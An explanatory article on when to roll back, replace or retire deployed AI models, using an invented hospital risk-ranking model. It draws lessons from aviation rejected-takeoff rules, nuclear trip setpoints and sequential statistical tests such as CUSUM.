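# When to roll back, replace or retire a deployed AI system

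## What do rollback, fallback and decommissioning mean, and what must be decided in advance?

Rollback, fallback and decommissioning are the main options when a deployed AI system stops working well enough or its operators no longer need it. A rollback returns the system to an earlier version or configuration. A fallback takes over while the system isn't trusted to do the work, and can be a simpler model, fixed rules, people or a safe stop. Decommissioning ends the system's use permanently and deals with its data, access rights and records, as well as the people and other programs that rely on its output.

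Most of these systems learn patterns from past data and apply them to new cases, so they work only while the new cases resemble the old ones. *High Time for Pathology AI*, an article on AI for diagnosing tissue samples, cites Vela and colleagues, who found that 91% of 128 pairings of a model with a dataset got worse over time. That figure covers several fields and is not an estimate for pathology tools. Hospitals have also had this problem with computer systems that prompt clinicians. Miliard, in *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*, reports a poll in which 93% of chief medical information officers had experienced at least one malfunction in such a system.

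### One hospital, three actions

Suppose a hospital runs a model that reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results every hour and ranks patients by their risk of dying or needing intensive care within two weeks. Nurses visit the highest-risk patients first. The hospital and its numbers are invented.

In March the hospital replaces version 3 with version 4, and within days the top of the list fills with people recovering well from minor surgery. The hospital then restores version 3. This is a rollback, and the earlier version it restores is the rollback target. It works only because somebody kept version 3 with its settings and knows what was running before March. For this reason, *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital keep its own record of the deployed version, even when a vendor supplies the updates.

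In October a fault in the laboratory's computer sends the model kidney-function values in the wrong unit. A rollback would not help, because every version of the model would read the same wrong values. As a fallback, the hospital switches the ranking off and the nurses return to a paper score based on pulse, blood pressure and breathing. Two years later the hospital buys bedside monitors that produce their own ranking. It decommissions the old model by ending its access to patient records, archiving its logs and warning the bed managers, whose staffing spreadsheet turns out to have been using the old scores.

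A model can be retired without having failed. The University of Wisconsin's health system used a model to predict crowded days in one emergency department and call in extra doctors. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its daily staffing and ended the call-in shift, so the model was no longer needed. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, count this as a successful retirement, separate from removal for poor performance. They also count one "non-deployment", a model that performed too poorly to enter clinical use. Because such a model is never released, nobody depends on it and there is nothing to roll back. Pausing development stops work on the next version, but the deployed version keeps ranking patients as before. Retraining uses newer data to make a new version, which may be worse than the one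 it replaces.

Practitioners use these words loosely. In the interview study *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), a "fallback model" can be a simple model or an old version, though going back to an old version is strictly a rollback. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* puts the criteria for suspending a system under the heading "decommissioning plan". In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) says the responsible committee decided to "decommission" its use, while *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) calls the same event a pause. The choice of word matters because a paused system needs a way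 to be restarted. *Decommission*, the guidance from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, applies the term to the entire production system and distinguishes it from retiring a single model or dataset.

### When stopping is safe

A model that picks patients for a courtesy call can stop for a week without harming anyone. Other systems do work that must continue, so planning to switch them off also means planning how that work will get done without them. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* gives the example of a clinic that times treatment with a cloud-based model. During an outage, the staff must return to manual protocols at once because the decision cannot wait.

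A fallback can have layers. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes Oralytics, an app that sent prompts to participants in a 70-day trial. If the app lost contact with its server, it followed a schedule saved earlier. If the server could not build a schedule, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. Random choice is acceptable for phone prompts but not for decisions on a hospital ward.

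The ranking model can move from the first group to the second without a change to its code. In its first month, the nurses still made all their own rounds. If the hospital later drops a round because the list seems reliable, switching the model off will leave some patients unchecked.

### Why an error rate hides the cause

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the right answer, a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, means that different patients are arriving. A change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, means that the same readings now carry a different risk. Many authors call only a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift. Drift is distinct from data corruption, which *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) defines as an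 upstream fault that changes the inputs the system observes but not the relation it should learn.

Drift also varies in speed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes sudden, gradual and incremental drift. In gradual drift, new patterns progressively replace old ones, while incremental drift passes through intermediate states with no clear boundary. Recurrent drift brings back an old pattern, as a flu season might.

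Suppose the hospital's error rate rises from 11% to 17%. One possible cause is real drift, such as a new infection that gives many patients a fever and a fast pulse although they recover without treatment. Another is a new ward for the elderly. If the model has always been wrong for 8% of patients under 65 and 23% of older ones, its overall error rate is 11% when one patient in five is older and 17% when three in five are, although it is no less accurate for either age group. A third possible cause is the laboratory's use of the wrong unit.

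The shape of the curve is of limited help. If errors jump by six points overnight and the hospital plots a thirty-day average, the average rises by 0.2 points a day for a month, which looks like a slow decline in performance. Corruption can also happen gradually, as when a sensor slowly loses its calibration.

But the remedies differ greatly. The new infection requires a model trained on new cases, because an earlier version would have learned the same outdated relation. The new ward raises the question of whether 23% was ever acceptable. The hospital should repair the laboratory fault and keep the spoiled records out of the training data. If it has already retrained the model on them, it should roll back, which is the case Sadeghian and colleagues mainly have in mind. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, therefore advises finding the precise cause of a decline before changing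 the model.

The Michigan case is an example of how hard that can be. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the false alerts to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it, across 24 hospitals. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. But the hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more alerts may have been correct. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

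Monitoring the inputs directly helps, within limits. A change in inputs alone can reduce a model's accuracy, as the ward for the elderly shows, and Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, accept that either kind of change can do so. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) goes too far in treating a change in inputs alone as harmless to the model, but it also describes such changes as a source of false alarms and needless, costly adaptation. Using data from seven Toronto hospitals, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found that a more sensitive version of one heart test produced no detectable shift, whereas changes in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests came with a marked loss of accuracy for patients with respiratory disease.

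### Label delay and canary release

The error rate is also delayed. Label delay, the time between a system's output and the moment anyone can know whether it was right, can last two weeks for the ranking model. Feng and colleagues suggest watching an earlier outcome as a stand-in, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts thirty-day survival. They also describe a problem that waiting doesn't fix. If the model warns of a crisis and the nurses prevent it by treating the patient, the records show a false alarm, so the model looks worse as its warnings improve and staff respond faster.

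Operators can limit the damage from a bad update with a canary release, in which they give the new version a small share of real traffic and compare it with the current version before wider release. In the scheme of Sadeghian and colleagues, the new version first handles one case in five, then all of them, while the old version keeps scoring in the background. The system rolls back if the new version's accuracy falls below the old one's by more than a set non-inferiority margin, the largest loss at which an update still counts as acceptable. Waiting for labels slows the process. At the default settings, labels come 800 cases late and the scheme waits for them three times, which accounts for 2,400 of the roughly 6,390 cases between the start of a drift and the adoption of a new model.

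A new version can pass a comparison with the old one even if both are bad, so there must also be an absolute floor, a minimum level of performance that any version must meet. Sadeghian and colleagues require the new model to beat a rule that always guesses the most common answer. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, that rule is 95% accurate and finds none of them, so the hospital would do better to base its floor on how many of those patients the model catches. A floor would have mattered for the Michigan sepsis model. According to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researchers tested it on hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and measured an area under the curve of 63%, against the vendor's 76–83%. This measure is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, and coin-tossing gives 50%. If the hospital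 had checked only for decline, it would have treated that weak performance as normal.

### The five parts of a plan

A usable plan settles five things before anything goes wrong: the quantity watched, the trigger, the person or mechanism with authority to act, the state to which the system moves, and the exit condition. A trigger is a condition, written down beforehand, that requires a stated action once it holds. An exit condition is what operators must show before a suspended or rolled-back system may return to normal use. The hospital's plan might look like this:

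| Part | If the model misses patients | If laboratory data fail |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity watched | Share of deteriorating patients whom the model had placed in its top tenth, counted weekly | Share of laboratory values missing or outside the usual range, counted hourly |
| Trigger | Below 73% (the absolute floor is 70%) | Above 5% |
| Authority | Medical director on duty | Automatic switch |
| State | Previous version, if the current one is under a month old; otherwise the paper score | Paper score |
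| Exit condition | A repaired version, running unseen in the background, reaches 75% for four weeks | 24 hours of clean data |

Without a quantity to watch, the hospital relies on complaints, which are more likely to reveal excess alerts than missing ones. Michigan's nurses noticed too many alerts because the alerts interrupted them, but staff may not notice when an alert fails to appear. For example, Miliard writes that in one Boston hospital, a reminder to check the thyroid of patients on a heart drug stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system.

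Monitoring a quantity is not enough unless the team also decides in advance what value will trigger action. Without a trigger, the figure can get slightly worse each week while staff argue each time about whether it is bad enough to act. Michigan acted on nurses' reports between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, and neither published account mentions a threshold set beforehand.

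Someone must then be able to act. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that an alert need not change what a system may do, and proposes that crossing a set boundary should automatically suspend or narrow the system's permissions until a person has judged the case. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes letting a named party outside the deploying team invoke at least one trigger for review. Michigan had a committee with the power to switch the model off, which is probably why nurses' complaints were enough.

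If the plan doesn't specify what to switch to, the medical director could turn off the ranking at three in the morning and find that the night staff have never used the paper score. A rollback can fail in the same way if the earlier version no longer works as well as it did.

The exit condition is the easiest part to forget. Without one, the system may return after one good day and fail again, or stay off because nobody wants to approve its return. Sadeghian and colleagues tie the exit condition to the cause of the failure. After corrupted data, retraining stays locked until 200 consecutive cases look clean or a long time limit expires. After a poor update, the lock is shorter and ends early if accuracy collapses while the data are clean. A plan can also specify when to withdraw a system permanently. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a study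 protocol from Oman, lists grounds for doing so, including the arrival of a better tool, and requires steps to remove the tool without disrupting routine care.

### Too late, or without need

Making a trigger more sensitive reduces the risk that it acts too late, while patients come to harm, but raises the risk that it needlessly takes a good model away from people it was helping. Needless alarms also wear out the people who receive them. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) describes on-call engineers who may face many false alerts and search old ones to learn which kinds deserve a response. Statistical methods can cap the rate of false alarms and then shorten the delay as far as the data allow, but no method can eliminate both. The right balance depends largely on the fallback. If the paper score is nearly as good as the model, a needless switch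 does little harm, so the trigger can be sensitive.

The hospital's plan sets the trigger three points above the floor because of this trade-off. Suppose the share of patients caught is falling by one point a week, outcomes take two weeks to arrive, and the medical director needs another week to investigate and act. If the trigger is set at the floor of 70%, the share will have fallen to 67% by the time the director acts. If it is set at 73%, the share will have fallen only to 70%, but a healthy model that normally catches 76% will occasionally drop low enough in a single week to set off the trigger.

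## How do aviation and nuclear power decide when to abort?

Airlines and nuclear plants have used written triggers for decades and have had time to learn where they go wrong. During takeoff, pilots must decide within seconds whether to abort, using a speed calculated before the aircraft moved. In a reactor, an instrument automatically starts the shutdown when a measured quantity, such as pressure, reaches a set value. We can therefore learn more from aviation about how people behave when a trigger fires, and more from nuclear power about where to set the threshold.

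### V1, the last moment to begin stopping

A rejected takeoff is one that the crew abandons after setting takeoff thrust and starting to roll. Few pilots get much practice at this outside a simulator. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, puts the rate at about one in 1,800 takeoffs, so a long-haul pilot may face one only every 25 years. The *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimates one in 3,000.

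The crew's reference point is V1, a speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. eCFR's *§ 1.2 Abbreviations and symbols* legally defines V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop, such as braking or reducing thrust, for the aircraft to halt within the calculated distance. It also defines V1 as the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue after the most critical engine fails and still reach the required height, normally 35 feet, within the takeoff distance.

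A single V1 can serve for both stopping and continuing because changing it makes one easier and the other harder. A low V1 leaves plenty of runway for braking, so a heavy aircraft can still stop. But an engine may then fail early in the roll, and the aircraft must be light enough to complete a long acceleration on reduced power. Raising V1 lowers the weight limit for stopping and raises the limit for continuing. The heaviest takeoff from a given runway is possible at the V1 where the two limits are equal.

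Many people call V1 the decision speed, but the FAA considers that name misleading. A pilot who starts deciding at V1 will start braking after it. The calculation assumes that the engine fails at least one second before V1 and that the pilot acts at V1. The rules then add the distance the plane travels in roughly two seconds, but only to cover the time the crew needs to move the controls. Near V1 a heavy jet typically covers 200 to 300 feet a second and gains 3 to 6 knots a second, so three seconds of hesitation add 9 to 18 knots. According to an opinion article in AeroSafety World (2011), regulators dropped an older definition of V1 because it had caused "a great deal of misunderstanding and disagreement".

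### Fewer reasons to stop as speed rises

At the start of the roll, a needless stop costs little. In one case the FAA describes, a warning horn sounded at 5 knots, and the crew left the runway, corrected a trim setting and took off normally. Stopping from high speed is harder on the aircraft even when it succeeds. A crew that rejected a takeoff at 155 knots after a bird strike ended up with most of its tires deflated. Airlines therefore accept fewer reasons for stopping as the aircraft accelerates:

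| Speed | Accepted reasons to stop |
|---|---|
| Below about 80 to 100 knots | Almost any fault or warning, including a system failure, a burst tire, an odd noise or slow acceleration |
| From there to V1 | An engine failure or fire, or a condition that affects safe handling |
| Above V1 | Only an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly |

Van Es puts the boundary between low and high speed at 70 to 100 knots, depending on the operator, with 80 and 100 the typical values. ICAO's *Takeoff Safety* training slides list eight reasons to stop at low speed and two at high speed. Most modern aircraft also suppress some system warnings from about 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet, so a minor fault is less likely to startle the crew into stopping. Crews must assume that any warning they still see is significant.

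The rule above V1 depends on having a tested alternative to aborting. Manufacturers demonstrate in flight tests that the aircraft can climb away after losing an engine. When the FAA reviewed accident records, it found virtually no commercial flights in which the crew chose to continue the takeoff and the aircraft then proved unable to fly.

Pilots also use the boundary to check their instruments. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, the monitoring pilot calls out 80 or 100 knots when their own airspeed display reaches it, and the flying pilot must respond promptly. The exchange confirms, while stopping is still fairly easy, that the two displays roughly agree and that neither pilot is incapacitated.

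### What happened after late aborts

Van Es collected 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. In 1993, a Boeing-led effort introduced the Takeoff Safety Training Aid, a package on the stop-or-go decision. With hindsight, van Es judged 51% of the earlier aborts unwarranted, against 44% of those from 1994 to 2008.

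Among the aborts that van Es could classify, the unwarranted share barely changed, from 60% in the first period to 58% in the second. The unwarranted share of all cases fell more, from 32 of 63 to 32 of 72, largely because the share that van Es could not classify rose from 16% to 24%. The rate of such accidents and serious incidents per takeoff fell by about a quarter, but better engines, better tires and the suppressed warnings may explain the drop as well as the training does.

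None of these figures gives the success rate of late aborts. The study includes only accidents and serious incidents, so it would normally omit a crew that began braking just after V1 and stopped with runway to spare. FAA estimates suggest that treating the 90% as a failure rate could be misleading. The FAA estimates that crews of Western-built jets rejected 143,000 takeoffs up to 2003, about 2% of them above 120 knots, and that there were 97 overrun accidents and incidents. Even if every overrun followed an abort begun above 120 knots, only about one in thirty of those aborts ended in an overrun. Many of them began below V1, however, so this doesn't give the success rate of late aborts either. The record of crews who kept going is just as incomplete, because airlines rarely report a successful takeoff with a fault to anyone outside the company.

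The sample is more useful for showing which decisions people find hard. From 1994 to 2008, 82% of the late aborts were not engine-related, compared with 77% before. Van Es suggests that an engine failure is relatively simple to judge, because the crew can read the engine instruments, compare the speed with V1 and apply a rule. For most other faults, the crew must work out what the symptoms mean, with little guidance from the certification rules. V1 itself is calculated for an engine failure, and the FAA cautioned in its *Takeoff Safety Training Aid Announcement of Availability* (1994) that it may not account for other failures or runway friction.

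A captain at Frankfurt rejected a takeoff because violent vibration convinced him the aircraft was unsafe to fly. The cause was a burst tire. In another accident, a cockpit side window opened four knots after V1 and the crew rejected the takeoff. The aircraft overran the runway, hit a blast fence and caught fire. Stopping above V1 can still be the right decision, and OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* cites the 2017 accident of an MD-83 airliner as an example.

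In 11% of the later cases, the crew decided to stop before reaching V1 but began stopping after it. In a simulator experiment at Cranfield, which van Es describes, pilots reacted faster as speed rose but more slowly again as they approached V1. Handing over control also takes time. In Boeing's simulator trials, runway margins were smallest when the first officer both called and carried out the stop, so Boeing recommended that the captain do both. Van Es points out that only six trials covered that arrangement, with an experienced captain playing the first officer, although Boeing later gained confidence in its advice by testing ordinary airline crews.

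### From safety limit to trip setpoint

Nuclear plants automate their fastest decisions. Engineers choose a trip setpoint, the reading at which a device starts a protective action such as shutting down the reactor. They choose it by working backwards from the harm they want to prevent, such as the danger from rising pressure.

The calculation starts with a safety limit. US regulations define this as a limit on an important process variable, set to protect the physical barriers that guard against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. If a plant exceeds it, the operator must shut down the reactor. The analytical limit is a lower pressure, at which engineers assume in the plant's safety analysis that protection will begin. They have calculated that if it begins by then, the pressure will stay within the safety limit.

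But the instrument could read too low and trip only after the true pressure has passed the analytical limit, so engineers subtract an allowance for measurement uncertainty from that limit. The result is the limiting trip setpoint, the highest setting at which technicians may leave the device after a test. The plant may choose a lower, more cautious setting for daily use.

The current US guidance on the allowance is *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021), in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses an industry standard. For each random source of error, the standard requires engineers to set a range and have enough data to be 95% confident that it contains at least 95% of the errors. If they lack the data, they must use a bounding estimate and document its basis.

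### The sum for drift

Independent random errors rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction at once, so engineers combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the analytical limit is 100 and the instrument has two such errors, of 1.5 and 2.0. Their combined error is √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5. Without drift, the limiting trip setpoint would be 100 − 2.5 = 97.5.

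Instruments also drift between calibrations. The NRC gives the example of a transmitter whose manufacturer specifies drift of 0.25% of its range per six months, in a plant that calibrates it only every 24 months. In the illustration, that is 0.25 units in each of four periods, and the setpoint depends on how engineers expect the four amounts to add up:

| Assumption | Drift over 24 months | Total allowance | Setpoint |
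|---|---|---|---|
| Drift always pushes the reading in one known, unsafe direction | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, added in full | 2.5 + 1.0 = 3.5 | 96.5 |
| Drift continues in one direction, but nobody knows which | 1.0, combined as a random error | √(2.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 2.69 | about 97.31 |
| Each period's drift is independent of the last | √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5, combined as a random error | √(2.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.55 | about 97.45 |

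Switching from the first assumption to the last moves the setpoint by almost a full unit. Most of that difference comes from whether the engineers treat the drift as a bias in a known direction, which they must add in full, or as one more random error.

A draft guide that the NRC published in 2014 would have required plants to multiply the six-month figure by the number of periods. Hutchins (2014) objected on the industry's behalf, in *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141*, that extrapolating from a short interval to a much longer one can produce an unrealistically large allowance. The drawback of a large allowance is that it brings the trip closer to normal operating conditions. The NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents* record that the draft drew more than 600 comments and that the agency abandoned it in anticipation of a revised industry standard. The 2021 guide describes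 both ways of adding up drift but does not itself prescribe either.

### Testing the instrument

A setpoint calculation depends on assumptions about the instrument, so technicians test those too. At each scheduled test, they measure the value at which the device trips before they adjust it. If this as-found value differs from the expected value by more than the as-found tolerance, the plant must evaluate whether the device is working as expected before returning it to service. After the measurement, technicians reset the device to within a separate tolerance of its proper setting.

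The tolerance applies in both directions. A device that has started to trip too early still protects the reactor, but it is not behaving as the calculation assumed and may shift the other way next time. The industry's Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF) notes that operators who check only the allowable limit may miss a malfunction. If a plant chooses a very cautious setting, the device can shift a long way and still trip before that limit.

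Caution therefore requires a large allowance in the setpoint calculation, so that the device trips before the pressure reaches the analytical limit, and a small tolerance in the test, so that a deteriorating device does not pass. In comments that Hutchins submitted, an engineer from Duke Energy pointed out that an inflated estimate of drift is conservative for the setpoint but hides degradation when technicians use it in the test.

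Suppose technicians set a device at 96.5 and find two years later that it trips at 97.3. It would still trip before the analytical limit, since a further 2.5 of random error would raise the trip point only to 99.8. The device has drifted by 0.8, so it passes the test if the tolerance allows 1.0 for drift. If the tolerance allows only 0.5, it fails and engineers investigate. A real tolerance would also include the device's basic accuracy and the error of the test equipment. A cautious designer can use the larger drift figure to calculate the setpoint and the smaller one to set the test tolerance.

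The NRC's *Issue 3* reports that 10% of the event reports plants filed from 1976 to 1978 concerned setpoints that had drifted beyond their permitted limits, which amounted to about 258 reports a year. The agency judged the safety significance to be very small, because plants detect and correct drift at regular tests and different kinds of instrument can usually trigger the same protection. In a serious accident, the measured variables also change so fast that a slightly misplaced setpoint causes little delay. The NRC was less reassured by duplicate instruments, because two identical devices that measure the same variable under the same conditions may well drift together.

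### How much of this applies to AI?

Deciding in advance is the easiest of these practices for the hospital to copy. Flight crews had a clear rule for engine failure, but most of the late aborts that ended badly had some other cause. Similarly, if the hospital's plan has a trigger only for falling accuracy, some of the hardest decisions will probably concern other faults, such as laboratory values in the wrong unit. A rule to stop "if the model seems unsafe" would be too vague to help the medical director much, as "unsafe to fly" was for the captain at Frankfurt. The plan should give concrete examples, and the staff should rehearse the switch, because they may otherwise go years without using it.

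There should also be fewer reasons to switch a system off as people grow more dependent on it. While the nurses still make all their own rounds, the hospital can switch off the ranking model over any odd result and take its time investigating. Once the hospital has dropped a round, it needs a stronger reason to switch the model off.

But a pilot who continues after V1 relies on an aircraft that has passed tests with a failed engine. A hospital that keeps a faulty model running usually has no comparable evidence that this is safe. If it only shortened its list of reasons to stop, it would be accepting more harm from the model. It also needs a fallback that works given how much the hospital now depends on the model. Automated driving has a similar problem, since a car that stops in the wrong place can cause a crash.

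AI also lacks a sharp point of commitment. V1 exists because the runway ends, and it applies afresh to every takeoff, unlike the retirement limits that aviation sets for aircraft structures. Dependence on an AI system grows through small decisions, such as dropping a round or hiring nurses who never learn the paper score, and nobody calls out the moment when stopping becomes dangerous. Unlike a pilot past V1, the hospital can make stopping safe again by bringing back the round and teaching the nurses the paper score. It would be sensible for the hospital to review its list of reasons to stop whenever it removes a manual check.

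The as-found test carries over well to AI systems, but one of its exemptions does not. The TSTF excluded purely digital components because nobody expects their results to change between tests. The code that calculates a model's weekly score may be equally stable, but it counts events that people record, and their habits change. If doctors start sending patients to intensive care sooner, the number of recorded deteriorations will rise even if the patients are no sicker. To check for this, the hospital could ask clinicians to classify the same 100 old cases every three months, without seeing their earlier answers. If they previously marked 40 as deteriorating and now mark 52, their standard has changed. As with the instrument, a shift in either direction should count. A second monitor offers little protection if it reads the same laboratory feed, just as identical pressure gauges may drift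 together.

The nuclear method is harder to apply to the trigger itself because the hospital has no physical limit to start from. A reactor's safety limit comes from what its barriers can withstand, while the hospital's floor of 70% is a judgment about how many missed patients are tolerable, and another committee could defend 65% or 80%. A single number also can't capture a model's condition. The model can catch the same share of patients overall while getting worse for the elderly or sending nurses many more needless alerts. Reactors monitor many variables too, each with its own setpoint, so the hospital could set a separate threshold for each important group and type of error, though each additional trigger would be another source of false alarms.

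The speed of failure also affects how long a measurement error delays the trigger. When pressure is rising fast, an instrument error of one unit barely delays the trigger. If the share of patients an AI system catches is falling by one point a week, an error of one point delays it by a week.

Measurement uncertainty causes the most trouble. The three points between the hospital's floor and its 73% trigger cover delay but don't allow for random error in the weekly figure. Suppose 200 patients deteriorate each week. If the share the model catches has really fallen to 70%, the weekly figure will sometimes be higher by chance, and the hospital needs an allowance of about five points to cover that error in 19 weeks out of 20. A nuclear engineer would add this allowance to the trigger, raising it to 78%. But the healthy model normally catches only 76%, so the alarm would go off in most weeks with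 nothing wrong. Pooling several weeks of patients would reduce the random error, but the pooled figure would take longer to show a real decline, so the hospital would need a larger margin for delay.

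## How can a trigger catch a slow decline without constant false alarms?

The more often the hospital checks its weekly figure, the more false alarms it gets, because each check is another chance for random error to push the figure past the threshold. Medical researchers had the same problem when they began analysing clinical trials before every patient had finished treatment.

### Why five looks give a 14% false alarm rate

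If researchers compare two equally good drugs at the conventional 5% significance level, with a single test at the end, they have a 5% chance of wrongly declaring one better. If they also test along the way and stop at the first significant result, that chance rises to 8% with two equally spaced tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred (Pocock, 1978, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*). If they never stop testing, a false alarm is certain. The 14% for five tests is lower than the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) they would get from testing five separate groups of patients, because each test in a trial reuses the patients from earlier tests, so the results tend to agree.

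The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each test. Pocock showed that running five tests at the 1.58% significance level keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. In his example, a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, the fifth analysis was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1.58% level, and he called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and loosens as data accumulate. Under their rule, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out beside Pocock's, the difference needed at each look, measured in standard errors, is a constant divided by the square root of the information collected so far. With five equally spaced looks, the first requires a difference √5, or about 2.2, times as large as the last. In terms of significance levels, the boundaries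 compare as follows:

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.58% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.58% | 4.1% |
| Overall false alarm rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is popular because interim analyses make the final test only slightly stricter. *REBOARREST, resuscitative endovascular balloon occlusion of the aorta*, the protocol for a cardiac arrest trial, plans three interim analyses and still tests its final result at a significance level of 4.3%. In the simulated online experiments of *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one interim analysis under this boundary raised the maximum sample size from 500 to at most 519.

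Boundaries like these suit a canary release, which has a planned end and can have a planned number of looks. The choice of boundary depends on which mistake the operator fears more. O'Brien and Fleming's guards against ending a trial on an early fluke. A hospital testing version 4 on a fifth of its patients may prefer Pocock's, because it allows an earlier stop if the new version is doing harm.

Once a version is in general use, monitoring has no final check to plan around, so operators can instead set a minimum average number of cases between false alarms. They can also limit the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period or over the monitor's entire life, two of the criteria in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026).

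### The CUSUM test

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, dates from a 1954 paper by Page on quality control. It keeps a running score of the evidence that something has become worse, so the operator doesn't have to choose between a weekly figure and a monthly one. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, describe the procedure. For each case whose outcome is known, the operator calculates the log-likelihood ratio

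z = ln(probability of this outcome after a decline ÷ probability of this outcome in normal operation)

and adds it to the score S. If the total is negative, the score returns to zero:

new S = max(0, old S + z)

The operator acts when S passes a threshold, h.

In an invented example, an insurer's model approves or rejects 10,000 claims a day. Auditors check a random 200 of them, and their verdicts arrive 30 days later. The model normally gets 5% of claims wrong, and the insurer wants to know if that rises to 7%. Each error adds ln(0.07/0.05), or 0.336, to the score. Each correct decision changes it by ln(0.93/0.95), or −0.021, so about 16 correct decisions cancel one error.

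Resetting the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero keeps a long run of good performance from hiding a later decline. At a 5% error rate, the sum falls by about 0.0034 per case on average. Without the reset, it would stand near −34 after 10,000 healthy cases, and it would then take another 9,000 cases at a 7% error rate to bring it back to zero.

Two relations govern the choice of h:

- The average number of cases between false alarms is at least eʰ.
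- The expected number of cases between a decline and the alarm is about h divided by the information per case.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the delay in terms of evidence. An operator who will accept only one false alarm in γ cases needs ln γ units of evidence before acting. Each case after the decline supplies a fixed amount on average, equal to the average value of z after the decline and called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average delay is therefore about ln γ divided by this divergence. When false alarms must be very rare, no method can have a shorter average delay, and CUSUM reaches that limit. The guarantee on false alarms goes back to a 1971 construction by Lorden, which *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) also uses.

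### From a threshold to a number of errors

Suppose the insurer tolerates one false alarm per 100,000 labelled cases, which is one every 500 days at 200 labels a day. Then h = ln(100,000), or about 11.5. The information per case is

0.07 × ln(0.07/0.05) + 0.93 × ln(0.93/0.95) ≈ 0.00377

and detection takes about 11.5/0.00377, or 3,060 labels. Collecting them takes 15 days, and the label delay adds 30, so the alarm comes about 45 days after the decline. By then the model has made about 9,000 extra errors, which is two extra errors per hundred claims on 10,000 claims a day for 45 days.

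The result depends heavily on the size of the rise. In the table below, the insurer tunes the test to each rise and keeps the same threshold:

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Information per label | Labels needed | Days until alarm | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.00099 | 11,600 | 88 | 8,800 |
| 7% | 0.00377 | 3,060 | 45 | 9,000 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 560 | 33 | 16,400 |

A small rise does less damage per day but takes much longer to detect, so the total damage is about the same. With the large rise, label delay accounts for 30 of the 33 days to detection, so more auditors would barely help. Even in the middle case, halving the label delay saves 15 days, while doubling the number of audited claims saves less than eight.

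Making false alarms rarer delays detection comparatively little. Making them ten times rarer adds ln(10), or 2.3, to the threshold, which delays detection by about 610 labels, or three days. The guaranteed average of 100,000 labelled cases between false alarms is also conservative. With these error rates, a standard approximation puts the true average in the tens of millions. If the insurer chose h by simulating a healthy model, a threshold near 6 would probably meet its target, and detection would take roughly 1,300 labels. But it is worth keeping the threshold somewhat higher than that, because Wang and Xie warn that CUSUM loses performance when the assumed rates are wrong. If the normal error rate is really 5.5%, false alarms will be far more frequent than the insurer calculated.

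All of these figures assume a sudden rise. Suppose the error rate instead climbs evenly from 5% to 7% over 100 days. With the test tuned to 7%, the test statistic doesn't tend to rise until the error rate passes about 5.9% on day 47, and the labels from that day arrive on day 77. A sudden rise would have set off the alarm a month earlier. The insurer should therefore tune the test to the smallest rise worth acting on, rather than to the failure it most expects.

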